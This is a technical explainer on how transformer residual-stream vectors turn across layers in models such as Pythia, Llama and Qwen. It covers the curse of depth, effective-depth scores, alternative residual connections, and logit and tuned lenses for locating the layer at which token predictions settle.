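$$\bar\theta_{\text{middle}} \approx \frac{k}{L}$$

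Here $k$ is a constant for the model family. Taking 0.45 radians per layer for the 24-layer Pythia-410m gives a $k$ of about 10.8. If the rule held exactly, each middle layer would turn the vector by 0.9 radians (52 degrees) in the 12-layer Pythia-160m and by 0.34 radians (19 degrees) in the 32-layer Pythia-2.8b. The middle angles would add up to 9 to 10 radians in all three models, so a deeper model would divide about the same amount of turning among more layers.

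At the first and last layers, however, Liu and colleagues found similarly large angles in shallow and deep models. As depth increases, the angles therefore stay large at both ends, while there are more middle layers and their angles are smaller.

This rule doesn't imply that the angle declines from layer to layer within a model. The angle could be the same at all the middle layers of each Pythia model, and the deeper models could still have lower averages. A decline within one model also wouldn't predict how its angles compare with those of a deeper model. It can be easy to confuse the two effects on a graph that shows both models against relative depth, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

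Lawson and colleagues found a similar trend with a different measure, the average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers, which increased with model size in the Pythia models they tested. They centred the vectors and left out the embedding, so neither a shared mean nor the large change of direction in the first layer can explain the trend.

Neither result isolates the effect of depth, because larger Pythia models are usually both wider and deeper. Two comparisons could help separate these factors. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b both have 24 layers but differ in width, so a rule based only on depth predicts the same average angle for both. Pythia-1b is larger than Pythia-410m but has only 16 layers, so the same rule predicts a larger average angle for Pythia-1b.

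### Newer models and exceptions

Qwen 3 follows the Llama profile only loosely. Csordás and colleagues found that its relative update size falls less in the later layers than Llama's does, especially in the 14B version. In the 32B version the order is reversed, and the early layers make smaller relative changes than the late ones. The pattern in $c$ was still similar in all the models they tested.

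*Bottom-up Policy Optimization* reports that attention updates in Qwen 3 consistently add to the stream's existing direction. The MLP updates are roughly perpendicular to the stream in the lower layers, point partly against it in the middle and align with it in the upper layers. In Qwen 2.5, the attention updates align noticeably less with the stream. A curve for whole layers can hide such differences because it depends only on the sum of the attention and MLP outputs.

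The evidence for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is less detailed. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Csordás and colleagues include it among the families whose second-half layers contribute much less than their first-half layers. This supports the view that later layers also contribute less outside Llama, but it does not show whether the change is sudden.

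*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* covers the widest range of model families, with models from about 120 million to 14 billion parameters. In most of them, later layers make smaller relative updates, and the updates go from nearly perpendicular to the stream in the middle layers to increasingly aligned with it. The main exception is Phi-1, a small model that Microsoft trained mainly on Python code, where $c$ appears to trend the other way. Phi-1.5 has the same number of layers and parameters, so the difference is more likely due to training than to model size.

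Training can also change how much a model uses its later layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* examines models that start shallow and gain layers in the middle during training. These models use their later layers more than models trained at full depth from the start, and their residual streams are structured differently. The weak second half is therefore common in deep models but not inevitable.

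### Steady decay, a step or a flat middle?

Of the three descriptions, steady decay from the first layer to the last fits worst. In most models the change rises at the end, and nearly the whole profile of Qwen 3 32B is inconsistent with steady decay. The description fits only without the ends, as in the graphs in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, which omit the first quarter of the layers and the last layer because the changes there are so large that they would make differences elsewhere hard to see.

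The trend across the middle layers can look flat or sloping depending on the graph's scale. That paper and Liu and colleagues both studied Pythia-410m, but the paper reports that relative update size generally declines in the later layers, while Liu and colleagues report roughly even angles. If the angle fell from 28 to 22 degrees across the middle layers, the curve would look almost flat on a graph that also shows turns of nearly 90 degrees. If the updates were perpendicular, the same fall would take $r$ from 0.53 to 0.40, a decline of about a quarter, which would be obvious on a graph without the ends.

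There is good evidence that the relative update size drops abruptly near the middle of Llama 3.1, since the drop appears at three model sizes. The pattern does not generalize well, because the update size falls less in the later layers of Qwen 3 and the angles in Pythia show no comparable break. The sign change in $c$ is more common than the drop in update size, but its position varies between families and it has little effect on the angle.

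In general, the residual stream's direction changes a lot at the first and last layers and much less in between. Across the middle layers, the amount of change may stay nearly constant, decrease steadily or shift abruptly, depending on the model and the measure. There is stronger evidence for the large change at the first layer, because the change at the last layer is small in OPT and the final normalisation may exaggerate it in Pythia.

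## Why do later layers turn the vector less?

Later layers turn the vector less partly because the residual stream gets longer as updates accumulate, and an update of a given length turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. Training can cancel this effect by making later updates longer, or strengthen it by making them shorter or pointing them along the existing vector. A decline in angular change is therefore weak evidence that the model has finished processing a token.

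### What addition alone produces

Take a starting vector of length 1 and add updates that also have length 1, each at right angles to the starting vector and to all the other updates. By Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths add up, so the vector has length $\sqrt{l}$ just before update $l$. Since the update is perpendicular to the vector, it turns it by

$$\theta_l = \arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}$$

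The vector has length 1, 2, 4 and 8 before updates 1, 4, 16 and 64, and these updates turn it by 45, 26.6, 14.0 and 7.1 degrees. The example involves no text, prediction or training, so the turns shrink without any token being resolved. Every update adds as much new material as the first. The turns also add up, and after 64 updates the vector points 83 degrees from its starting direction.

This simple case cannot produce the large change at the last layer, and it only partly explains why deeper models make smaller turns. In it, the average turn falls roughly with the square root of the number of layers, so a model four times as deep would turn the vector about half as much per layer. Liu and colleagues found that the turn in the Pythia models fell in inverse proportion to depth, which would mean about a quarter as much per layer. Gahtan and colleagues divided each update's length by the length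 of the vector after the layer, and the average was 0.54 in the 12-layer Pythia-160M and 0.18 in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. That is a threefold fall, compared with 2.3-fold under the square-root rule and 5.3-fold under inverse proportion. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in much besides depth.

### Exponential growth gives a flat curve

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, the vector's length grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, according to measurements from 2023. If the updates are perpendicular to the vector, this growth rate fixes the turn. With $g = 1.045$ as the ratio of new to old length,

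$$r = \sqrt{g^2 - 1} \approx 0.30, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{1}{g}, \qquad \theta \approx 17^\circ$$

Each layer turns the vector by the same angle, because the updates lengthen at the same rate as the vector. With perpendicular updates, the angle can therefore fall with depth or stay constant, depending on how the length of the updates changes.

The 17-degree figure depends on the updates being perpendicular to the existing vector, and in GPT-2 XL they apparently are not. The measured sublayer outputs are too short to produce the observed growth unless they point partly along that vector. If $c$ were 0.3, a relative update size of 0.13 would be enough for 4.5 percent growth, and the vector would turn by less than 7 degrees per layer. The curve would still be flat as long as $c$ stayed the same, but much lower.

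A flat curve is also possible without growth. If $r$ is 0.45 and $c$ is −0.22, an update turns the vector by 26 degrees but leaves its length unchanged, because it removes part of the old vector while adding a new component. Pythia-410m may be closer to this case. Liu and colleagues found little change in length across its middle layers, which each turn the vector by about 26 degrees. Perpendicular updates of that size would make the vector about ten times as long over 22 layers.

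The vector's length also doesn't grow at a steady exponential rate in every model. It grows faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 model, and it falls near the last layer in some models from EleutherAI, the group that developed Pythia.

### Why the vector might grow

The usual explanation is that normalisation makes it hard for a sublayer to erase what is already in the stream. To erase a component, the sublayer has to write the same component with the opposite sign and the right length, but it reads a normalised copy of the stream, which doesn't contain the stream's length. Weights that write new information at a greater length may be easier to learn, and they reduce the old information's share of the vector. If the stream grows 4.5 percent per layer, a contribution that no later layer reinforces loses half its share about every 16 layers.

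*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument using the simple case. After $L$ independent updates of length 1, the vector has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, so the next layer needs an output of about that length to overwrite it. If every layer's output were as long as the vector and perpendicular to it, each layer would lengthen the vector by 41 percent and turn it by 45 degrees. GPT-2 XL's growth corresponds to perpendicular updates about 30 percent as long as the vector. Any fixed ratio of update length to vector length leads to exponential growth, and the ratio determines the rate.

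In GPT-2 XL, at least some of this growth comes from the weights. The combined matrices through which attention heads read and write grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When researchers fed random vectors of a fixed length to the MLPs, the outputs from layers 30 to 43 grew at the same rate as they do on real text, although they were longer overall. Longer inputs therefore cannot be the whole cause. These tests don't explain why training produces the growth, so overwriting remains a hypothesis.

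Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, works against longer updates. But many training set-ups exempt the normalisation constants $\gamma_i$, so larger constants can lengthen a sublayer's output without penalty. Franke and colleagues suspect that this caused the growth in their own half-billion-parameter model. Where the penalty restrains the updates, the stream should grow faster than they do and the angle should fall, as it does in Llama 3.1. Confirming that weight decay is responsible would require comparing models that differ only in weight decay.

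### The curse of depth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that pre-norm makes deep layers ineffective. It reports that nearly half the layers in models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families do less than expected, and attributes this to exponential growth in the variance of the stream's components. When a vector's components average about zero, their variance is the vector's squared length divided by the number of components, so growing variance means the vector is getting longer.

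Length affects how a layer responds to its input because of the derivative of the normalisation. For one sublayer $F$ at a single position, with RMSNorm and the trained constants counted as part of $F$,

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{after}}}{\partial h} = I + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert h\rVert}\,J_F\,(I - \hat{h}\hat{h}^\top)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $J_F$ describes how the output of $F$ responds to its input, and $\hat{h}$ is the vector scaled to length 1. The second term is the sublayer's response to a change in the stream. If the vector becomes ten times as long and $J_F$ stays the same size, this term shrinks to a tenth of its size. The derivative then approaches the identity, so a change in the stream has little effect on what the layer adds and passes through almost unaltered.

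The weak point is the assumption that $J_F$ stays the same size. If the sublayer's weights grow in step with the stream, the second term does not shrink. Exponential growth also sets a minimum size for the updates, because a vector can become 4.5 percent longer only if the update is at least 4.5 percent as long as the vector. An update of this minimum size points exactly along the vector and doesn't turn it. Later layers can therefore turn the vector very little while it grows exponentially, but only if their updates mostly lengthen it. The positive values of $c$ that Csordás and colleagues found in the second half of the Llama models fit this account better than an explanation based on growth alone.

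Measurements of the sublayer outputs also support part of the argument. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that the variance of the stream grew substantially with depth in its 16- and 32-layer models, while that of the attention and MLP outputs grew only moderately. The paper suggests that the residual path itself may contribute to the growth. This is expected in the simple case, because a sum of unrelated updates gets longer as more are added, even if the updates themselves do not get longer.

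Correlation between updates and the stream makes the stream's growth harder to predict. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives limits on the variance by assuming that a sublayer's output is uncorrelated with the stream. The paper does report a correlation, which in theory speeds up growth, but the variance in its models stayed moderate.

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. This slows the growth of the stream but also shrinks the later updates. In the simple case, if each update shrinks in proportion to its input, update 16 turns the vector by 6.9 degrees instead of 14.0, and update 64 by 3.0 degrees instead of 7.1, because the updates shrink by a larger factor than the vector does.

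Training can compensate with larger weights, so this calculation doesn't settle what happens in a real model. There are signs that it has to compensate. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten designs and found that LayerNorm Scaling worked best with a learning rate five times that of standard pre-norm. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that LayerNorm Scaling didn't improve the use of later layers on any of three measures and concentrated computation in earlier layers. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) proves that its replacement for pre-norm can keep the variance even lower than LayerNorm Scaling does, but lower variance alone doesn't show that later layers do more.

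The curse also doesn't make additional layers useless at ordinary depths. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers. With pre-norm, the loss improved up to 256 layers but got worse at 512. With LayerNorm Scaling, it got worse beyond 96 layers, even at the best learning rate for each depth.

### How the effective-depth score works

Gahtan and colleagues' effective-depth score has a reference value, which helps separate the similarity that addition alone produces from similarity with other causes.

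For each layer $i$, they collect the average vectors of 10,000 text passages into a matrix $H_i$ with one row per passage, and centre each column. The similarity of two layers is their centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_i, H_j) = \frac{\lVert H_j^\top H_i\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_i^\top H_i\rVert_F\,\lVert H_j^\top H_j\rVert_F}$$

The norm with subscript $F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 0 if the components of one layer's vectors have no linear relation to those of the other's across passages, and 1 if one layer's vectors are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's.

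Next, they average the similarity over all pairs of layers that are $k$ layers apart and call the result $\hat\varrho(k)$. In Llama 3.1 8B, $\hat\varrho(1)$ is 0.964. Combining the values for all distances, with each distance weighted by its number of pairs, gives a single score, which simplifies to

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(H_i, H_j)}$$

This score is 1 divided by the average similarity over all ordered pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. It is 1 if all layers are alike and $L$ if no two layers have anything in common, because then only the $L$ pairs of a layer with itself add to the average.

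For the reference value, Gahtan and colleagues assume that all updates have the same covariance and no linear relation to one another, and they leave out the embedding. The state after layer $i$ is then the sum of $i$ unrelated updates, and it shares all of them with the state after a later layer $j$. Its similarity to that state is $i/j$. The average over all pairs is $(L+1)/2L$, which gives

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

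This is always below 2. A 32-layer model in which every layer adds something unrelated to all the rest would score only 1.94.

Fifteen of the sixteen models score below their reference values, by 21 to 44 percent. The table shows five of them, with the average similarity computed from each score.

| Model | Layers | Score | Reference | Difference | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1.46 | 1.92 | 24% below | 0.68 |
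| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 24% below | 0.68 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 1.18 | 1.95 | 40% below | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 32% below | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 18% above | 0.43 |

Gemma 3 12B, the exception, also falls below the reference after corrections for unusually long vectors. To find the general cause of the gap, Gahtan and colleagues made the reference more realistic in steps. Using each model's actual update sizes did not close the gap, and neither did including the embedding. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, every model scored above the new reference. The gap therefore comes mainly from correlated updates, although the real states are more varied than this simplified calculation predicts.

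Updates can be correlated in this sense and still point in different directions. Suppose the update at layer 20 is always the update at layer 10 rotated by 90 degrees in the same way. The two are perpendicular for every passage, but each can be computed exactly from the other, and their CKA is 1. So the result can agree with Liu and colleagues, who found that successive updates point in largely unrelated directions. Counting such relations as correlation also makes the reference very strict, because each layer computes its update from a stream that contains the earlier updates, and we should expect some relation between them.

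Relative to the reference, trained models and copies with random weights score very differently. Llama 3.1 8B scores 1.11 with random weights and 1.47 after training, while Qwen3.5-4B falls from 1.50 to 1.09. As a fraction of depth, the differences are at most 0.018, which looks small because all the scores lie close to the bottom of that scale. Accumulation keeps the score near or below 2 with or without training, but training determines where in that range it falls.

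Model families also change differently during training. OLMo 2 13B stayed 40 to 43 percent below the reference from initialisation to 5 trillion training tokens, while Pythia-1.4B went from 44 percent below at 2 billion tokens to 26 percent below at 300 billion.

Gahtan and colleagues also tested the residual connection directly. They trained a 12-layer character-level model on Shakespeare's works and multiplied the stream by a constant before adding each update. With a constant of 0.75, the average relative update size rose from 0.32 to 0.82, but the score hardly changed. Constants of 0.5 and 0.25 did raise the score, but those models predicted no better than one based only on how common each character is. The experiment shows that updates can grow much larger without changing the score much, but it was too small to establish that a higher score is incompatible with good training.

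The paper warns against reading the score as a count of the layers a model uses. Llama 3.1 8B scores 1.47, which is less than 5 percent of its 32 layers, but even in the reference case, where no layer repeats another, the score is only 6 percent of the number of layers.

### Residual connections that change the curve

If accumulation limits how far later layers can turn the vector, using a different rule to combine layer outputs should change how far they turn it. Researchers have tried several such rules.

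Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams, four in DepthBench. Each sublayer reads a learned mixture of the streams and writes its output back to them with learned weights. Another set of weights mixes the streams together, so old information can fade or move between streams instead of staying in a fixed sum. The manifold-constrained version, mHC, restricts the mixing weights to keep training stable, and DeepSeek-V4 uses a design of this kind.

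Attention residuals replace the sum with a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs. The weights depend on the token and add up to 1, so the result cannot be longer than the longest vector in the average. The full version stores every earlier output, while a block version saves memory by storing sums over groups of layers. The open-weight model Kimi K3 uses attention residuals.

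Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gate Residuals*, keep several streams and update each one by interpolation:

$$s' = (1 - \beta)\,s + \beta\,F$$

Here $s$ is a stream, $F$ is the sublayer's output and $\beta$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. The new stream is never longer than the longer of $s$ and $F$. If $s$ and $F$ are perpendicular and equally long, a gate of 0.1 turns the stream by 6.3 degrees, however many layers came before. Exponential growth has a similar effect in an ordinary model, since it also reduces the share of old information by a fixed proportion at each layer, but unlike the gate it requires ever larger outputs.

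In the standard pre-norm model that Zheng and colleagues trained for comparison, the angles between layers shrank with depth. In the gated model, most streams changed direction sharply at certain depths, which differed between streams, but one stream barely changed direction. At 36 layers, the best gated model reached a loss of 2.586, compared with 2.592 for full attention residuals and 2.621 for pre-norm. The advantage over pre-norm is clear at all three sizes they tested, but the one over attention residuals is small.

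A lower loss doesn't show that the additional turning caused the improvement. DepthBench comes closer to testing this, because Wang and colleagues varied depth while keeping the parameter count near 400 million. Their models ranged from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones, and each design used its own best learning rate. If a design makes good use of depth, its loss should fall as the model becomes deeper and narrower.

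With pre-norm, the loss rose from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32. Over the same range, it fell from 2.729 to 2.699 with hyper-connections and from 2.751 to 2.718 with full attention residuals. Both methods kept improving up to 70 layers. Narrow models have fewer embedding parameters, which leaves more for the layers, but the trend held when Wang and colleagues fixed only the number of parameters in the layers. At 1.6 billion parameters, more depth still helped with full attention residuals but no longer clearly helped with hyper-connections.

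These two designs also had larger and less even angles between layers than pre-norm did, and were more sensitive to the order of their layers. In the last three quarters of a 32-layer model, swapping two layers changed the loss by more than 15 percent for 46 percent of pairs with full attention residuals, 35 percent with hyper-connections and 8 percent with pre-norm. This suggests that the later layers are more specialised in these two designs, although sensitivity to order could also be a sign of fragility. The falling loss is better evidence that the additional layers are useful.

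However, larger angular changes were not enough to keep the loss falling as layers were added. Block attention residuals produced sharp changes at the boundaries between blocks, but the loss was lowest at 20 layers and higher at 32. Wang and colleagues found a likely reason in the learned weights. Until the first block is complete, the model gives almost no weight to its layers' outputs and keeps reusing the embedding. This affects the first 8 layers of the 32-layer model.

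mHC also had uneven angles, though less so than unrestricted hyper-connections, and its loss was lowest at 24 layers. Its restricted mixing makes the four streams increasingly alike, so later layers have fewer distinct routes to earlier information. Its overall loss was still good, which means that a design can improve a model without making greater depth more useful.

The angles are not fully comparable between designs. For hyper-connections, Wang and colleagues joined the four streams into one long vector. For attention residuals, they measured the mixture that each layer receives, which can change direction just because the weights on earlier outputs change. A larger angle in a model with attention residuals may therefore reflect a different selection of earlier outputs, with little new computation in the layer between the two mixtures.

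## At which layer does the model's prediction for a token settle?

Predictions settle at different layers for different kinds of token. In two 32-layer models, the model's final prediction first ranks top around layer 5 on average if it is a determiner such as "the", and around layer 20 if it is a noun, verb or adjective. These figures depend on the lens and on the definition of settling. Part of the gap exists because common words are the default guess in early layers, before the model has used much of the context. In most of the newer models tested with a simpler lens, more than half of the tokens settle in the last quarter of the layers.

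### The logit lens

The logit lens treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. It normalises the vector after layer $l$ and applies the model's own output weights:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U)$$

The final vector is $h_l$ plus all later updates, so applying the lens to $h_l$ amounts to setting those updates to zero. At the last layer, the lens returns the model's actual output.

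*interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, introduced the method on GPT-2. After the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early top token was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". Many other early predictions were also wrong but sensible. When the text repeated the earlier phrase "when people say plasma" up to "say", the model had the seemingly easy task of copying the next word, but "plasma" became the top token only in the last few layers.

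The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. A model could rotate the vector at every layer and compensate in later layers, which would leave its output unchanged but make the lens return nonsense. The post suggests that GPT-2 doesn't do this because residual connections make it easy to keep the same coordinates and weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

The lens does fail on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. They also found a bias towards certain tokens. To measure it, they averaged the lens's distributions over many positions, did the same for the model's final distributions, and compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

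$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

This measure is zero if the lens's average prediction is identical to the model's. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was around 4 to 5 bits. That is far more than the 0.0068 bits between the average predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B.

Belrose and colleagues give two causes. The later updates that the lens leaves out may not average to zero, and the way the vectors vary across tokens drifts with depth, often changing sharply at the final layer. If the final layer changes the coordinates in this way, the lens may decode every earlier vector incorrectly and make predictions appear to settle at the end, even if the information was there long before.

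### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for both causes with a trained matrix $A_l$ and a trained vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\,W_U)$$

The vector $b_l$ can stand in for the average of the missing updates, and $A_l$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. The correction initially changes nothing. Training then minimises the average of $D(p_L\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l))$, where $p_L$ is the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's own prediction, the loss doesn't reward a lens for predicting the text better than the model does. Each lens was trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens. On 16.4 million other tokens, tuned lenses had much lower perplexity and much smaller bias than logit lenses.

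A trained lens might rely on information in the vector that the model ignores. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the layer-18 vectors of Pythia 410M whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the running model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the vectors' components along the ten most influential directions with values from other texts. The outputs of the lens and the model changed in more similar ways at later layers, so the tuned lens is less certain to reflect how the model uses the vector in early layers.

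The training objective causes two further problems. First, the tuned lens can predict the model's output before the model has computed it. If a vector indicates that the sentence is about Marie Curie's childhood, the lens may predict "Warsaw" because it has learned that this word usually follows, even though the model has not yet recalled the city.

The second problem appears when a vector contains little information. In the extreme case, it contains none, and the lens has to give the same distribution $q$ at every position. Its average loss is then

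$$\text{constant} - \sum_v \mathbb{E}[p_L(v)]\,\log_2 q(v)$$

which is lowest when $q(v)$ equals $\mathbb{E}[p_L(v)]$, the average probability that the model gives to token $v$. The top token is therefore whichever token has the highest average probability, such as "the" or a comma. A well-trained lens should have a common word as its default guess.

### First crossing, final crossing and settling layer

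Let $v^*$ be the model's final top token, and let its rank at layer $l$ be 1 plus the number of tokens that the lens scores higher. Its first crossing of rank $k$ is the earliest layer at which its rank is $k$ or better. Its final crossing is the earliest layer from which its rank stays at $k$ or better. The settling layer is the final crossing for $k = 1$:

$$l^* = \min\{\,l : \mathrm{rank}_{l'}(v^*) = 1 \ \text{for all}\ l' \ge l\,\}$$

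Belrose and colleagues call the layer at which the prediction settles the prediction depth. It describes only the top token, and doesn't show whether the residual stream vector keeps changing direction after that layer or whether the model could skip the remaining layers.

Suppose an invented 12-layer model has read "Marie Curie grew up in" and finally predicts "the". A lens gives these results:

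| Layer | Top token | Rank of "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 1 |
| 2 | the | 1 |
| 3 | a | 2 |
| 4 | a | 4 |
| 5 | Paris | 6 |
| 6 | Paris | 3 |
| 7 | the | 1 |
| 8 | Poland | 2 |
| 9 to 12 | the | 1 |

The first crossing of rank 1 is at layer 1 and the final one is at layer 9, which is the settling layer. With a threshold of rank 5, the first crossing is still at layer 1, but the final one is at layer 6.

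The first crossing can be misleadingly early because it counts a match even if later layers overturn it. A tiny change in the probabilities can also make the settling layer misleadingly late. For example, if "a" moved barely ahead of "the" at layer 11, the settling layer would jump from 9 to 12.

Another common measure is the match rate, the share of positions at which a layer's top token equals the final one. Every settled token matches, and every matching token has crossed rank 1 at least once. At any layer, therefore,

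$$\text{share settled} \;\le\; \text{match rate} \;\le\; \text{share that has crossed}$$

A match rate of 60 percent at some layer means that at most 60 percent of tokens have settled by then.

### From common words to specific ones

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* gives the most detailed results, using tuned lenses for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers cut English Wikipedia paragraphs at random points, had each model predict the next token, and recorded the top-ranked token at every layer. They also grouped tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia, where the ten most common make up 23 to 25 percent of the text.

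At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top guesses were among these ten tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most common made up about 10 percent of early guesses and roughly four times that share of final predictions. The other models showed a similar shift.

Most early predictions changed by the final layer. In Pythia, this happened to about 80 percent of first-layer predictions that were among the ten most common tokens, and to close to 100 percent of those outside the hundred most common.

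The first layer seems to contribute more than word frequency, since 20 percent of its guesses matched the final prediction. If the lens always guessed "the", it would match only as often as the model finally predicts "the". That is probably much less than 20 percent of the time, because the ten most common tokens together account for about a third of final predictions. The first-layer vector also contains the current token, which helps predict the next one. For example, "the" often follows "in".

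The paper then sorted the final predictions by part of speech, with 100,000 prefixes for each model and category. Determiners first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early, while adjectives, verbs and nouns reached it closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top guess was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction if that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark.

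### The first token of a fact comes last

For factual recall, the researchers used MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts, and kept the cases where the model produced the correct token. The table gives the average layer at which that token first reaches rank 1 in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers.

| Token | Approximate layer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token answer | 15 | 1,397 |
| Three-token answer, first token | 27 | 409 |
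| Three-token answer, second token | 20 | 846 |
| Three-token answer, third token | 12 | 924 |

The model has to recall a place to produce "New" after "The Statue of Liberty is located in". Once "New York" is in the text, "City" follows easily. The table fits this explanation, although the averages cover different numbers of prompts and so don't all describe the same facts. That difference probably doesn't explain the order, because the first token settles latest on average even though its average covers only answers whose beginning the model knew, which should be the easier ones.

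The paper also claims that facts with several tokens are harder to recall than facts with one. In Llama 3 8B, single-token answers appeared around layer 20 and the first tokens of longer answers around layer 25. However, tokenisers tend to split rare names into more pieces, so the difference could be due to rarity. The difference also disappeared for incorrect answers, whose endings the researchers identified with Google's Gemini 2.5. In those answers, later tokens still tended to appear at earlier layers than the first token.

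### Two phases in multiple-choice answers

The same four models also answered questions with a fixed set of options, with four worked examples before each question. The tasks were MMLU, an exam with answers A to D; SST, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative; and tests of inference and paraphrase. The valid options usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the layers. Their order then changed over the remaining layers until one came out ahead. In Pythia-6.9B, the middle layers were somewhat biased towards A on MMLU, and "positive" was ahead on average on SST until the last layer.

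The researchers tested this account with activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another. They took the vector at the position where Pythia was about to answer an SST question and put it at the same position and layer in a run on an MMLU question. Pythia still answered with A, B, C or D when they replaced the vector in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in a later one.

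This result doesn't depend on a lens. It shows that later layers no longer replace the set of options once the vector contains it. But the copied vector might already contain the choice of "positive", so the result doesn't show that the model chooses among the options only in those layers. Copying vectors between two MMLU questions with different answers would test this directly, by showing at which layer the chosen letter starts to move with the vector.

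The paper also used the tuned lens to estimate where the first phase ends, taking the earliest layer at which the top-ranked tokens are exactly the valid options. This estimate matched the patching results for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but came too late for Llama 3 8B, where the invalid option "neutral" stayed near the top on SST and one of the four letters sometimes appeared in lower case on MMLU. The agreement in three models is useful support for the patching results, but the main text's claim that the lens matches the model's behaviour "very nicely" doesn't hold for Llama 3 8B.

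### Do easy tokens really settle early?

If "the" is the default guess in early layers, every position where the model finally predicts "the" has an early first crossing, whether or not the model has used the context. The results for determiners therefore may not show that models finish easy predictions sooner.

In the paper, function words also settle before content words when measured by final crossings, so matches that later layers overturn cannot explain the order. The match rates show the same difference. But neither measure removes the effect of a default guess.

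In a hypothetical 32-layer model, the lens returns "the" at every position until layer 15, where the model computes all its predictions at once. If the final prediction is "Warsaw", its first and final crossings are both at layer 15. If it is "the", both are at layer 1, because "the" ranks first at every layer. At layer 10, the match rate is 100 percent for "the" and zero for "Warsaw". By all three measures, "the" settles early, although the model computes both predictions at the same layer.

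Another reply is that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does, so it doesn't inflate the probability of common tokens. However, the training objective produces matching averages even when a vector contains no information. The paper also argues that a bias from training should appear at every layer, because every layer's lens is trained on the same objective, whereas common guesses dominate only the early layers. But the lens defaults to common tokens only when the vector contains little information, which would also happen mainly in the early layers.

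The logit lens doesn't help answer this question. Its predictions at early layers are mostly outside the 1,000 most common tokens, probably because it cannot decode the vectors at those layers and most tokens in the vocabulary are rare.

The strongest reply comes from training a new tuned lens with "the" given a thousandth of its normal weight. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers, as before, so the lens doesn't seem to favour it merely because it came up so often in training. The test covers only one word, and the published example is from one model. It also doesn't show that the early layers' predictions use much context, because the model's own vectors could favour "the" there and still reflect very little of it.

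A fairer test starts from the early guess instead of the final token and counts how often that guess is overturned. In an invented example with 100 positions, the first-layer guess is "the" at 40, and the final prediction is "the" at 8 of those 40 and nowhere else. Every final "the" has a first crossing at layer 1, but 32 of the 40 guesses, or 80 percent, are overturned. That share matches the one in Pythia-6.9B for the ten most common tokens. Someone who saw only the first layer could not tell which 8 guesses would match the final prediction. Most early guesses of this kind are therefore provisional, including many that turn out to be right.

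Showing that the model resolves "the" early would require comparing positions where "the" is the final prediction with positions where it isn't. If the lens gives "the" a much higher probability by layer 5 at the positions where it is the final prediction, the vectors already contain the relevant context. If the probabilities are similar, the early crossing only reflects a default prediction of "the" regardless of context.

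The facts are better evidence that easier tokens need fewer layers. "City" is not a default guess, so an early crossing after "New York" must depend on the words before it. Default guesses could still affect the averages if many second and third tokens are common words such as "of", but they can't easily explain why a name's first token crosses so much later than the rest.

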